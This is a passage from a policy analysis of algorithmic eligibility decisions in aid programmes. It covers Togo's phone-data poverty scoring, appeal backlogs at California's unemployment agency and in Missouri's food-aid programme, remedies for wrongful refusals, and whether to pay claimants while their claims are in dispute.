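2. They surveyed 8,915 phone users in September 2020 about their households and belongings. They matched the answers with records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments, and trained a model to estimate daily spending from those records for every subscriber in the country.

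The researchers gave the government a list of phone numbers for people in the chosen cantons whose estimated spending was below $1.25 a day. Applicants dialled a short code and entered details from their voter cards. The software paid them at once if their canton and number qualified.

The model used more than 850 measures of phone use. Where people called from mattered a great deal, as did calls at night, mobile data and mobile money. An applicant whose number was missing from the list had not failed any single measure, so she would not have known what to dispute even if she had seen all of them.

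### How many poor people the score missed

Aiken and colleagues tested the method by comparing the 29% of survey respondents it would have selected for payment with the poorest 29%. For the rural programme, they measured poverty with a short questionnaire about belongings and family. For a hypothetical nationwide programme, they used the spending recorded in the three-hour interviews. The table gives each method's exclusion error, which is the share of the poorest 29% it would have missed.

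| Method of choosing | Rural programme | Nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
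| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| A well-calibrated household questionnaire | not measured | 37% |

The phone score beat every method that the government could have used in the rural areas, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. The questionnaire would have missed fewer, but Togo had no register holding the answers for every household. Its 37% miss rate is also probably too low, because questionnaires become less accurate as they age. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the phone score would rank a poor person as poorer than a better-off one about 70% of the time, compared with 64% for choosing by prefecture and 50% for guessing.

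At these rates, if 100,000 people like those in the rural survey applied, the programme would pay 29,000 and refuse 71,000. About 15,400 of those refused would be among the poorest 29%, so if everyone refused appealed and reviewers made no mistakes, about 22% of refusals would be overturned. Rerunning the claims on corrected data, as Brazil did, would not remove these errors, because they would occur even if every phone record were accurate and up to date.

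The 53% figure is only as accurate as the questionnaire used to define poverty. That questionnaire explained 48% of the variation in household spending across Togo, and a version designed for rural areas explained 17%. The test also covered only phone users, and in rural areas 71% of men owned a phone, compared with 33% of women. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but that comparison left out women without phone records.

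Many other people never received a score they could dispute. Of 245,454 subscribers who tried to register for the rural programme, 28% never succeeded, and registration took four attempts on average. In November and December 2020, 27% of registrations did not match any phone records, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or registered with ones they rarely used.

### What the complaints line could do

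The ministry in charge hired a call centre and opened a free phone line for problems with registration and payment. Raftree reports that people who had received nothing could also call. GiveDirectly's *Aperçu du programme*, a page for applicants, gave the number for questions and complaints. It said that the charity could pay only 57,000 people and that the programme would identify the most vulnerable after they registered, but it did not mention phone records, a score or an appeal.

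Lawson and colleagues' diagram shows that people whom the software did not select received no message, because a later change in the eligible areas or criteria might include them. Those who heard nothing typically called the line, and the operator told them that the programme could still consider them. This was partly true, because the programme added 100 more cantons in April 2021. By the end of August it had paid 138,531 of its 519,972 registrants. But a caller couldn't tell whether she was early in a queue, had no score, or had a score above the limit, and without a formal refusal she had no decision to appeal.

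An operator on the phone line would have struggled to say more, because checking a score required the call records, which the researchers never gave to anyone else, including the government. This protected people from officials who might have wanted to trace their contacts or movements. A programme could keep this protection and still allow checks if the researchers, with the claimant's consent, reran the score and told the agency only the result.

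Debenedetti's headline figures for the programme cover registrations, recipients and money paid, but not complaints. Evidence of wrongful refusals came from surveys. Raftree describes plans for extensive in-person surveys to document these refusals, especially among women, older people and those who could not read. Aiken and colleagues had also planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but postponed it indefinitely when Covid-19 cases rose again.

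Recalculating the score might not have helped people whose circumstances had changed. In a randomised trial of Novissi payments, surveys showed that the money improved recipients' food security, mental health and view of their own economic position (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*). Estimates from phone data did not show similar gains, although related methods had predicted wealth and consumption accurately. A phone score that misses an improvement may also miss a recent loss, and many appeals after a disaster would be about such losses.

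### "You would have been paid if..."

Agencies could try to make scores easier to challenge by giving people counterfactual explanations, which describe what change in the data would have produced a different result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Software can produce these explanations easily without revealing how the model works, and most people understand them. Huang and Grote (2026) argue that they are much more useful for future applications than for challenging a past decision.

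Their main reason is that many such statements are true at once, and which one is useful depends on what the person wants to do. Someone planning a new application needs to know about something she can change. Someone contesting a decision needs to know whether the model relied on something it should have ignored, such as ethnicity, which she usually can't change. The agency chooses which statement to send, and it has little incentive to send one that exposes its own mistake. A complete answer would also have to test every combination of forbidden characteristics, which means seven combinations for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

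A mistake in the data is easier to find without counterfactuals. Huang and Grote recommend that the decision-maker show people the record and ask whether it is correct. Disputing an outcome is harder, because the claimant has to know which fact about herself makes the prediction unreliable. The man with thalassaemia, for example, could contest his prediction only if he understood how his illness affects iron.

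For the widow in Togo, the statement might be "you would have been paid if you had made fewer calls abroad". She could not use it to contest the decision, because she did make the calls. It would be even worse as advice, because she would have to call her son less to be classified as poor, which she already is. If many applicants followed such advice, phone use would also predict need less accurately. A more useful notice would give her the estimate and the limit, and ask for evidence that she lives on less than the limit.

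Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit is necessary because many answers could reveal private data or let somebody copy the model. They accept that the proposal would cost money and that better-off people might learn to manipulate their results. In a relief programme with hundreds of thousands of refusals, few claimants would get a case worker.

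### Letting claimants test the score

Stewart proposes a similar right that people could use before going to court. They could submit changed data and see whether the decision changed, without access to the model's code. He bases the proposal on the 168 legal cases about algorithms that he studied, in which claimants with some access to the evidence nearly always won and those without it nearly always lost.

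Partial access appears to have been enough to win. Claimants who could see results or patterns, but not the full data or the system's logic, won 56 of 58 completed cases. Those with full access won 45 of 51, and all six losses were against online platforms, which American law shields from liability. In one successful case, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup after results across many applicants showed that its software rejected older people, a pattern no single rejected applicant could have seen.

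Lack of access may also cause delay. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the other 140. Stewart classified all the cases himself, which is another reason to be cautious about the figures. He bases the right on fairness, arguing that people should be able to present evidence whether or not it changes the result.

A right to test the score would help relief applicants who dispute their data. A family could ask the agency to recalculate the score without the brother's payments and see whether it qualified. Published results by region and sex would help groups contest the model, as they helped the commission. Neither would help the widow, whose data are correct, because she needs someone who can hear new facts and overrule the score.

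### Checking the stated reason against the rules

An agency's explanation can also be wrong in law, even if it sounds reasonable. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes software built to find such cases in CalFresh, California's food-aid programme. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a language model to turn the state's eligibility rules into logical statements, each linked to its source regulation. They took the agency's stated reason and the facts of the claim from 50 published appeal decisions, and used a logic program to check whether the reason, facts and rules were consistent. If not, the program identified the conflicting rule.

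Suppose a rule excludes students unless they work at least 20 hours a week, and an agency refuses a woman "because you are a student" although her file shows that she works 25. The check would fail and point to the exception for working students. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla found violations in explanations that looked complete to human readers. A failed check means that the stated reason does not justify the decision, but the woman may still be ineligible for another reason, such as her income. The method also depends on the language model's version of the rules, so a mistake in that version could flag a sound explanation or miss a faulty one.

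How well this would work for a predictive score depends on what the law requires. If the law entitles people who live on less than $1.25 a day to relief, a letter that cites phone use gives only an estimate of whether the claimant meets that condition, not proof. A logical check could expose the gap. If the law makes the score itself the condition, the letter will pass the check even if the estimate is wrong, and the claimant will have to challenge the law or the model.

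### Putting people in a queue instead of refusing them

Agencies can now copy Togo's approach. *GiveDirectly and Center for Effective Global Action*, a profile of the two organisations' work, reports that they published the method as open-source code and that GiveDirectly launched pilots in other countries. Shrinking aid budgets may make ranking more attractive. Humanitarian aid from the main donor countries fell by 35.8% in 2025, according to figures cited by Nowak (2026) in *AllotNet*. *Poverty Mapping* warns that digital selection can miss the most marginalised people in places where few people own phones.

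Nowak's AllotNet is a small model that ranks households for aid and is designed to learn from people's judgements about who should come first. Under his rule, it may put people in a queue for a human reviewer, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". The reviewer can see how much each criterion counted, ask why a household ranks where it does, and overrule the ranking. Nowak has trained the model only on an artificial population whose preferences he set in advance. It passed all 16 of his checks, which shows that it can recover known preferences. Its household scores agreed fairly closely with food-consumption scores in three household surveys (correlations of 0.70 to 0.80) and weakly in a fourth (0.29), but the model uses the food score as one of its inputs, so some agreement was built in. The tests do not show whether real reviewers would correct the model's mistakes, and Nowak does not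 treat human oversight as a guarantee.

The rule prevents a score from becoming a final refusal unless a person has looked at the case. But when money runs out, the people at the bottom of the queue go without relief, as if the software had rejected them. If an agency can pay only 29,000 of 100,000 applicants, the other 71,000 may wait like the callers in Togo, with no decision to appeal. The agency therefore needs to set a date by which every applicant receives either payment or a refusal with reasons.

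Raftree describes a related approach in which people with good scores are paid quickly and everyone else goes to another form of assessment. In Uganda in 2020, GiveDirectly invited and paid everyone whom phone companies linked to poor areas, without scoring individuals, and offered a second route by enrolling others through community organisations. An applicant there would have had to show only that she lived in the area, which is much easier than proving an estimate of her spending wrong.

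A second assessment takes more work when it has to measure need. Giving each of the 71,000 people a 40-minute phone interview, like the one the researchers used in Togo, would take 100 interviewers about 12 weeks, and the first rural phase of Novissi paid people for five months. The interviews would also miss some eligible people, since even a well-calibrated questionnaire missed 37% of the poorest in the nationwide simulation.

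## How the review workload grows and what keeps it manageable

In the Togo example, 100 interviewers would need about 12 weeks to interview 71,000 refused applicants. Appeals put a similar demand on staff, which an agency can estimate before it makes any payments.

### From decisions to working days

Three quantities determine the number of appeals:

> reviews = decisions × share refused × share of refused people who appeal

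The agency in the invented example decides 1,000,000 claims and refuses 44% of them. Refused claimants appeal in 20% of cases, which creates 88,000 reviews. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 29,300 hours. A reviewer with six productive hours a day can decide 18 appeals in that time, so 100 reviewers would finish in 49 working days, or nearly ten weeks.

The next table keeps the 100 reviewers and changes the other assumptions.

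| Change | Appeals | Minutes each | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88,000 | 20 | 49 |
| The software makes half as many wrongful refusals | 82,000 | 20 | 46 |
| The software refuses 54% of claims | 108,000 | 20 | 60 |
| 40% of refused people appeal | 176,000 | 20 | 98 |
| Each review takes 10 minutes | 88,000 | 10 | 24 |
| Each review takes 30 minutes | 88,000 | 30 | 73 |
| 54% refused, 40% appeal and 30 minutes each | 216,000 | 30 | 180 |

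A delay of 98 working days is about four and a half months, which is how long the average pandemic cash transfer lasted, so the last successful appellants would get their money as the programme closed. Because the quantities multiply, three changes that each look tolerable produce a combined delay of more than eight months in the last row.

The appeal rate depends a great deal on how people appeal. The share of refused applicants who appealed seems to have been at least five times as high with South Africa's electronic form as with FEMA's signed letter. An easy form is fairer to claimants, but an agency that offers one should expect several times as many appeals and use the form to collect the evidence reviewers will need.

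The total amount of work does not determine how long people wait, because that also depends on when the appeals arrive:

> backlog tonight = backlog this morning + appeals received − appeals decided

If the 88,000 appeals arrived evenly over 60 working days, the agency would receive about 1,470 a day. Its reviewers can decide 1,800, so hardly anyone would wait. If the same appeals arrived over 20 working days, the agency would receive 4,400 a day, and the backlog would grow by 2,600 a day to 52,000. The last person to appeal would then wait 29 working days. Disasters tend to produce this kind of surge because most people apply in the same few weeks.

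A monthly grant is even harder to manage. Suppose the agency decides all one million claims again every month, as SASSA does with its grant. With 21 working days in a month, 100 reviewers can decide 37,800 appeals, and the backlog grows by 50,200 every month. The agency needs about 233 reviewers to stop the growth, and more to clear the cases already waiting. The number of months needed to clear them is the backlog divided by the difference between appeals decided and appeals received each month. With 240 reviewers, a single month's backlog of 50,200 would take more than 18 months to clear. With 300 reviewers, it would take about two.

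### California's backlog in 2020

A backlog grows quickly when cases arrive much faster than staff can review them, as happened at California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department, in 2020. The agency's figures cover first checks on new claims, not appeals, but appeals build up in the same way. From May to July, its software sent about 40% of claims, an average of 24,000 a day, to staff who could process roughly 2,000 a day when the pandemic began. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the backlog peaked at 1.7 million claims in September. Every claim in it was at least three weeks late, and many were several months late.

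A backlog that grows by 22,000 claims a day reaches 1.7 million in 77 days. At the department's early speed of 2,000 claims a day, someone at the end of that queue would have waited more than two years, so the department had to do more than reorder the claims.

Hiring could hardly have closed the gap, because the department would have needed twelve times as many staff, or staff who worked twelve times as fast. The figures imply a total of about 60,000 claims a day, and the early staff could have kept up if the software had referred about 3% of them instead of 40%. The department probably had little slack even before the pandemic. If it referred the same 40% of the 40,000 claims it received in a normal week, staff had 16,000 a week to check, which is at least as many as they could process.

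The referrals provided very little protection against fraud. If the strike team's rate of one fraudulent claim in 500 held across the backlog, about 3,400 of the 1.7 million delayed claims were fraudulent.

In September the department began using ID.me, a commercial version of the automated identity check that the strike team had recommended. The Legislative Analyst's Office credits the service with substantially speeding up payment. The office also reports that the company's chief executive admitted misleading clients about how it used their customers' faces. Besides matching a claimant's face to one identity document, ID.me had searched large databases of faces, a method that privacy experts consider prone to error and racial bias. The office thought the service was worth adopting in the emergency, but advised legislators to consider alternatives before keeping it.

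An agency can also cause a surge in checks itself, as the department did in December 2020 when it suspended 1.1 million accounts and told the owners to verify their identities.

### Missouri's food-aid phone lines

California's staff at least had the delayed claims in their files, but Missouri refused food aid to thousands of people who could not reach an official by phone. Applicants to the state's part of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) had to complete an interview within 30 days. Software refused the application of anyone who had not, however often they had tried to call. SNAP is ordinary welfare, not disaster relief, but a disaster agency that relies on a phone line could fail in the same way.

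In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), Judge Douglas Harpool of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri wrote that callers hung up on 32% of the calls that entered the interview queue. In July 2023 the average wait to speak to someone was over fifty minutes. More than half of that month's refusals were procedural, meaning the applicant had not completed the interview but had not been found ineligible. The phone system also cut off 64,053 interview calls that month before they reached the queue, or about 3,200 every working day.

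If the queue was full, software added two hours to the estimated wait, and if the result ran past closing time, it played a recording and ended the call. The lines were open until 6 p.m., but in the first half of 2023 the system routinely began cutting off calls by 2 p.m. In early 2023 the department rewrote the recording to list other ways to get help and started to label the calls "redirected" instead of "deflected", but these callers still could not complete an interview by phone. Because they never entered the queue, their calls did not count towards the average wait, so an agency that cuts off more callers can report shorter waits.

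The alternatives had little capacity. The department offered 15 phone appointments an hour for the whole state. Applicants shared these with people who had other business, and callers heard about them only if they got into the queue. Dialling software also phoned applicants, but called most of them only once. It did not call back people who answered but had no time for the interview.

*Holmes v. Bax* (Shepherd, 2026), the appeals court's decision in the same case, describes what this meant for the people who sued. Mary Holmes called at least eleven times in a month and waited on hold for more than two hours on several occasions. She never reached an official, and the department refused her application. Denise Davis applied three times. The department did not register her first application, and it refused the second because she had not completed an interview, although she had called several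 times a week. She then called at least thirteen times about the third. The department interviewed both women after they joined the lawsuit, and they then received food aid. If it had interviewed Davis for her second application, it would have avoided the third application and at least thirteen calls.

Judge Harpool of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled against the state in May 2024. A year later, in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), he found no progress. Callers to the interview line in March 2025 waited almost 50 minutes on average, and 48% of applications failed solely because of the interview. He ordered the department to keep waits to 20 minutes for 90% of callers and to refuse no more than 20% of applications for a missed interview.

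In September 2025, 37% of refusals were still for that reason alone, according to NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. This may be an improvement, but the two figures may not be comparable because the court's is a share of applications and the lawyers' is a share of refusals.

In August 2026 the appeals court agreed that the department had violated the due process rights of Holmes and Davis, because a hearing after the refusal comes too late for somebody who needs food. But it held that individuals cannot sue under the sections of the food-aid law the plaintiffs relied on. It also cancelled Harpool's order and returned the case to him, so his limits on waits and procedural refusals no longer bind the state. Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit* reports that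 Missouri had argued the order went far beyond what the individual plaintiffs needed.

### How repeat calls add to the load

People who need food and cannot get through by phone tend to call again. For example, suppose 1,000 new people call a phone line each day, staff can answer 800 calls, and every answered call settles the matter. Suppose also that 80% of callers who fail to get through try again the next day and the rest give up.

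On the first day, 200 callers fail to get through, and 160 of them call again the next day. Staff face 1,160 calls on the second day and 1,288 on the third. Volume levels off at 1,800 calls a day, of which 1,000 go unanswered. At that point, a line that is 20% short of staff misses 56% of its calls.

Each day 200 people give up, which is the difference between the number of new callers and the number the line can handle. If the share of callers who try again rose to 90%, the line would receive 2,800 calls a day and 200 people would still give up. Persistence affects who gets through and how long everyone waits, but only adding capacity or requiring fewer calls can reduce the number of people who give up.

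Daw and colleagues built a much fuller model of this process for Missouri, using daily reports on four call centres from September 2021 to December 2023 that came out in the lawsuit. At three of the four, callers abandoned 57% or 58% of their calls. The model counts every reason for calling:

> calls = new applicants + callers who hung up and try again + callers who return with missing documents + people renewing their benefits

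A caller who hangs up either gives up for good or tries again, within hours or days later. A caller who gets through either completes the application or has to find a payslip and call back, which the model assumes takes about nine days. Successful applicants call again after six months to renew. The researchers replace individual callers with steady flows and solve for the point where the flows balance.

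At one congested centre, staff received about 2,930 calls a day, and the model attributes only about 620 of them to new applicants. At another, the figures were about 2,400 and 700. Much of the rest is repeat traffic, but the split is uncertain because the reports count calls, not people, and Daw and colleagues had to assume how often people redial. Congestion can't explain all the other calls, since even at a centre where callers waited less than two minutes, the model attributes only about 165 of 712 daily calls to new applicants. Many of the others there would be from people renewing or returning with documents.

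Repeat calls affect how many staff an agency should hire. Federal guidance refers to a standard formula, Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up never call back and so relieve the queue. To bring the average wait below one minute, the formula gives 125 staff at the first congested centre and the new model gives 194. At the second, the figures are 203 and 217. The gap is proportionally largest at the smallest centre, where the formula gives 13 staff and the model 52. That centre already had about 32 staff and waits of over four minutes, so the formula did not fit it, and the two congested centres give a better idea of the usual error.

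The model also lets an agency compare hiring with other changes. On an overloaded line, making calls 10% shorter reduces waits as much as hiring 10% more staff. Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to bring waits below two minutes. Daw and colleagues calculate that the department could reach that target with 50 more staff if it halved the length of calls, or with no more staff if it cut their length by 75%. The 75% cut is hard to believe because, at the centre they used for these estimates, it would leave an official between five and six minutes to ask about income, housing and everyone in the household.

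Hiring more staff can increase repeat calls. If many answered calls end with a request for another document, answering more calls means more applicants have to call back. An agency in that position would gain more from telling applicants what to have ready before the interview than from hiring.

The study also mentions a field experiment in Los Angeles in which letting applicants call for an interview at a time that suited them raised approvals by 6%. Missouri had a federal waiver to run its interviews in a similar way, but this approach can shut claimants out when nobody answers the phone.

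Repeated inquiries about pending cases can also overwhelm an appeals system. Suppose one in ten of the 88,000 appellants in the million-claim example phones each week, and the same 100 reviewers spend five minutes on each call. At the start, those calls would take up about a quarter of the reviewers' day. If every appellant phoned once a week, the calls would take more than twice the reviewers' total hours, leaving no time to decide appeals. An automatic text message giving each person's place in the queue and an expected decision date would prevent some of these calls at little cost.

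### What each remedy does to the queue

An agency can reduce the review work or increase its capacity to do it. The table shows the effect of each main option on its own in the million-claim example, in which the software refuses 60,000 eligible people and only 12,000 of them appeal. The calculations assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that one outdated payroll file caused half of the wrongful refusals.

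| Remedy | Appeals for staff to review | Working days | Eligible people never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88,000 | 49 | 48,000 |
| Use a current payroll file before deciding | 82,000 | 46 | 24,000 |
| Bulk correction of the payroll error, before reviews begin | 82,000 | 46 | 24,000 |
| Recheck appealed cases on new data and approve those that pass | 82,000 | 46 | 48,000 |
| Cut each review to 10 minutes | 88,000 | 24 | 48,000 |
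| Approve every appeal still undecided after 30 working days | 54,000 | 30 | 48,000 |
| Add 100 untrained staff who pass on half of their cases | 88,000 | 33 | 48,000 |

The remedies that shorten the queue most do nothing for the 48,000 eligible people who never appeal. Correcting the payroll error gets half of them paid but hardly shortens the queue, because most appellants in the example are ineligible. An agency that judges its redress channel only by waiting times will therefore tend to choose the wrong remedy first.

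#### Fewer wrongful refusals at source

Correcting the data or the rule before the software decides saves eligible people the wait. How much work it also saves depends on the share of refusals that are wrong. If the software wrongly refused a third of eligible people instead of a tenth, the agency would face 116,000 appeals. Bringing the error rate back to a tenth would remove 28,000 of them, almost a quarter. In a programme like Missouri's, where about half of refusals were procedural, removing a single obstacle could save much more work, though some of the applicants would prove ineligible when interviewed.

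#### Bulk correction by cause

A bulk correction made after the decision helps the same people, but later. A random sample of 1,000 refusals would be enough to find the payroll fault, and if each took an hour to review, 100 reviewers would finish in less than two working days. That is about two minutes of staff time for each of the 30,000 people who would then get their money. Individual appeals in the same example take almost two and a half hours of review for each eligible person they help, because reviewers must also read the appeals that fail.

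These figures leave out the cost of changing the software, and they depend on there being a single, identifiable cause. Missouri, unlike the state in *Barry v. Lyon*, had no single fault that it could correct for everyone at once. The nearest equivalent would be to reopen every application that software had refused for a missed interview if phone records showed that the applicant had tried to call. The department would still have to interview those people, so reopening their applications would lengthen the queue until the department had more capacity.

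#### Automatic approval on new data

An agency can also recheck each appeal against current records before a reviewer opens it and approve the claims that now pass, as Brazil did for people who had sued. Claims that still fail should go to a person, because the record may still be wrong. In the example, rechecking only the appealed cases avoids 6,000 reviews. The agency already has the software to recheck all 440,000 refusals, which would turn this remedy into a bulk correction.

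If reviewers start on the backlog a week before the new payroll file arrives, they will spend time on cases that the software could have cleared.

#### Shorter reviews

Halving the length of a review halves the delay, provided that reviewers still recognise good cases. If the shorter review found only 70% of them, 3,600 eligible appellants would wrongly lose their appeals in the example. An agency should try to save time on tasks other than judging the evidence. Reviewers work faster when the appeal form asks for the right proof and the payroll entry is already on the screen. Software that sorts documents might also help, although American rules reserve food-aid interviews for civil servants.

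Handling time also varies from case to case. Suppose half of the appeals involve only a missing document and take 5 minutes each, while the other half concern disputed income and take 35, so the average is still 20. If one team handles only the missing documents, 44,000 people get an answer after about 3,700 hours of work, or six working days for 100 reviewers. The whole queue still takes 49 days, but half of the appellants get their decision in little more than a week.

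#### Approval by default at a deadline

An agency can automatically approve appeals that staff have not decided by a deadline. In the example, reviewers would decide 54,000 appeals in 30 working days and the agency would approve the other 34,000, about 4,600 from eligible people and 29,400 from ineligible people. More people would probably appeal once they learned that an undecided appeal might be approved. If the appeal rate doubled, the agency would approve 122,000 undecided appeals, most of them from ineligible people.

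The rule would be much less wasteful if the agency applied it only to groups in which most people are likely to be eligible. The agency can identify these groups by sampling. Reviewers would then spend their time on cases where an automatic approval would probably be a mistake.

Missouri already had a default at a deadline, but it worked against applicants because software refused anyone without an interview after 30 days. Harpool's 2025 order would have barred the department from refusing people for a missed interview if they had made reasonable attempts to complete one. The phone system's records would have proved many of these attempts, such as being cut off more than once or waiting over 15 minutes on two occasions. Visiting an office or booking an appointment also counted. Applicants would still have needed an interview before receiving anything, so the order would have stopped wrongful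 refusals without approving ineligible people. Applicants would still have been left waiting, however, and a relief agency would have to decide whether to pay them in the meantime.

#### Surge staff

Agencies often respond to a backlog by borrowing staff, and the difficulties are best documented at FEMA. On 1 November 2024, weeks after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 9 of the 2,585 staff in the group that helps survivors apply for aid were available to deploy, according to GAO. FEMA called on about 1,290 volunteers from other federal agencies and reassigned some of its own grant managers. FEMA officials said that the less experienced staff had more difficulty helping survivors and often had to pass applications to senior colleagues, which caused delays and added to the senior staff's work. GAO's *FEMA Staffing Shortages Could Mean Disaster for Future Response Efforts* (2025) reports that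 the backlog of applications passed on in this way had reached nearly 500,000 by December 2024. These were applications, not appeals, and GAO does not say how many were passed on because of poor training or how long they took to clear.

Surge staff can be limited by how many cases experienced reviewers have time to settle. Suppose the relief agency adds 100 newcomers to its 100 experienced reviewers, and each newcomer handles 18 cases a day but passes half of them on. Experienced reviewers spend the usual 20 minutes on each case passed to them, so the newcomers settle 900 cases a day and the experienced reviewers settle 1,800, including the 900 passed on. Doubling the staff has raised output by only half, from 1,800 to 2,700. With 200 newcomers, the experienced reviewers would spend all their time on the 1,800 cases passed to them each day, and any further recruits would create a growing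 backlog.

The limit depends on the share of cases that newcomers pass on, which falls if the agency gives them one narrow task. FEMA's outreach about proof of ownership in Puerto Rico led to nearly 150 approvals for each person assigned to it. The work may have suited less experienced staff because it involved a single question and one set of acceptable documents. The agency needs to identify the main causes of refusal before the extra staff arrive so that it can train each of them in one cause.

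Surge staff may also be harder to find when an agency needs them. GAO reports that FEMA expected to have about 600 volunteers available for the 2025 hurricane season, less than half the number it used the year before, partly because other federal agencies had cut staff. FEMA also lost almost a tenth of its workforce between January and June 2025.

#### Combining the remedies

An agency can combine remedies. Suppose the agency in the example corrects the payroll error for everyone before reviews begin, which leaves 6,000 eligible appellants. Clearer notices then lead half of the 76,000 ineligible people who would have appealed not to do so, and better forms cut each review from 20 minutes to 15. The same 100 reviewers would have 44,000 appeals and finish in 18 working days instead of 49. The agency would pay 36,000 of the 60,000 people it had wrongly refused, compared with 12,000 if it relied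 on appeals alone. The other 24,000 would still be unpaid, and to find them the agency would have to look for the next most common cause of error.

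## Who bears the loss while a claim is in dispute

Even if an agency decides every appeal within 18 working days, it must choose whether to pay claimants while they wait. Eligible claimants bear the loss if it withholds payment, while the public bears the loss if it pays ineligible people and cannot recover the money. California stopped payment on more than a million unemployment claims in December 2020, but seven months later it began paying people while it was still checking their eligibility.

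### Comparing the two losses

For each dollar in dispute, the comparison depends on three numbers: the probability that the claim is valid (p), the dollar value of the harm an eligible claimant suffers by waiting for it (h), and the share of wrongful payments the agency later recovers (r).

> expected loss from withholding = p × h
>
> expected loss from paying = (1 − p) × (1 − r)

Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being valid (p = 0.8), delaying a dollar that is owed does 50 cents of harm (h = 0.5), and the agency recovers 10% of wrongful payments (r = 0.1). The expected loss per dollar claimed is 40 cents if the agency withholds payment and 18 cents if it pays. Paying has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than (1 − r) ÷ (h + 1 − r). The table shows this threshold for different values of h and r.

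| Harm of waiting, per dollar | Threshold if the agency recovers 10% | Threshold if it recovers 68% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 90% | 76% |
| $0.50 | 64% | 39% |
| $1.00 | 47% | 24% |

The US Department of Labor expects states to recover at least 68% of ordinary unemployment overpayments. In the pandemic programmes they recovered between 5% and 14%, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA and State Workforce Agencies Need to Do More* (2025).

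Estimating the harm of waiting takes some judgment. Someone with savings who gets back pay in two weeks loses little, but a family that loses its home may lose far more than the payment was worth. If a claimant gives up and never receives the money, the harm is at least the full amount of the payment. The harm also grows the longer a claimant waits, so a slow review strengthens the case for paying while the claim is in dispute.

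The probability p that a claim is valid can also change. If criminals learn that an agency pays on request, they file more false claims and p falls. The formula also leaves out the distress of honest but ineligible people who have to return money they have already spent.

### California stops 1.1 million claims

In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department hired Pondera, a company owned by Thomson Reuters, to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims that predated the department's ID.me identity check. Pondera's software gave the claims fraud scores, and the department stopped payment on 1.1 million without telling the claimants first. Claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, or the department would close their accounts permanently. At least 600,000 of the 1.1 million stopped claims were legitimate, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

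News reports at the time gave a figure of 1.4 million, as did the California Employment Development Department (2021) in a letter to the state's auditors. That figure included over 150,000 people whom the department had asked about matters other than identity, which explains part of the difference.

Many claimants learned of the suspension on New Year's Eve. The department began sending ID.me links in batches on 6 January, LAist reported, so some people lost their income before they had any way to restore it. A claimant named Flores told Lookout Santa Cruz that her claim was on hold for the third time, although she had sent every document the department requested. She could not pay her January rent. Legitimate claimants typically went several weeks without benefits, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022).

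A fraud score is hard to dispute, for the same reasons as a phone-based estimate of poverty. But the department was only asking people who they were, and most honest claimants could have answered before losing any money. Soon after the suspension, the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested a three-week grace period (ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*), and it later suggested 30 days.

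### The fraud behind the suspension

The department had good reason to act. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total. The Department of Labor replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", but did not dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic (Government Executive, *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says*, 2023).

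California's losses were concentrated in the federal programme for the self-employed, which at first let people certify their own eligibility without proof of identity or work. By October 2021 the department considered about $20 billion of its payments, or 11% of all benefits, likely fraudulent. In January 2021, the California State Auditor (2021) reported more than 1,700 claims from a single address and about $810 million paid on claims in prisoners' names.

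Withholding money from someone using a stolen identity harms no eligible claimant, and the state rarely recovers the money once it has been paid. The auditor's main complaint about the December review was that it came too late. The department had already paid $19.5 billion on the flagged claims, so stopping them could only prevent further payments.

The auditor also criticised an earlier freeze, in which Bank of America blocked 344,000 accounts at the department's direction. The department had no plan for restoring the legitimate accounts.

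### Why an unanswered identity check is weak evidence

California identified which suspended claims were legitimate by seeing who completed an identity check. Not completing the check did not prove fraud, but the department estimated $1.3 billion of fraud in the ordinary state programme by counting people who had not confirmed their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office gives two reasons why honest people might not reply. Many had already used up their benefits and had nothing to gain, and others had tried to send documents and given up.

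Sending documents often did not help. During the pandemic the department disqualified 3.4 million claims for failing to respond to requests for information, mostly identity documents, while each of its field offices held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of these claimants appealed, and the appeals board overturned 78% of the decisions. Errors may have been less common among claimants who did not appeal, but they would have to be very rare for a failure to respond to be reliable evidence of fraud.

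Some people don't reply even when doing so could get them paid. After the federal government widened eligibility for the self-employed programme, the California Employment Development Department sent online forms to about 53,000 people it had previously refused. Fewer than 10,000 replied, and about 4,000 of them qualified, according to the department's *Employment Development Department Issues Unemployment Insurance Program Updates* (2022). The department then planned to send paper letters to those who had not replied.

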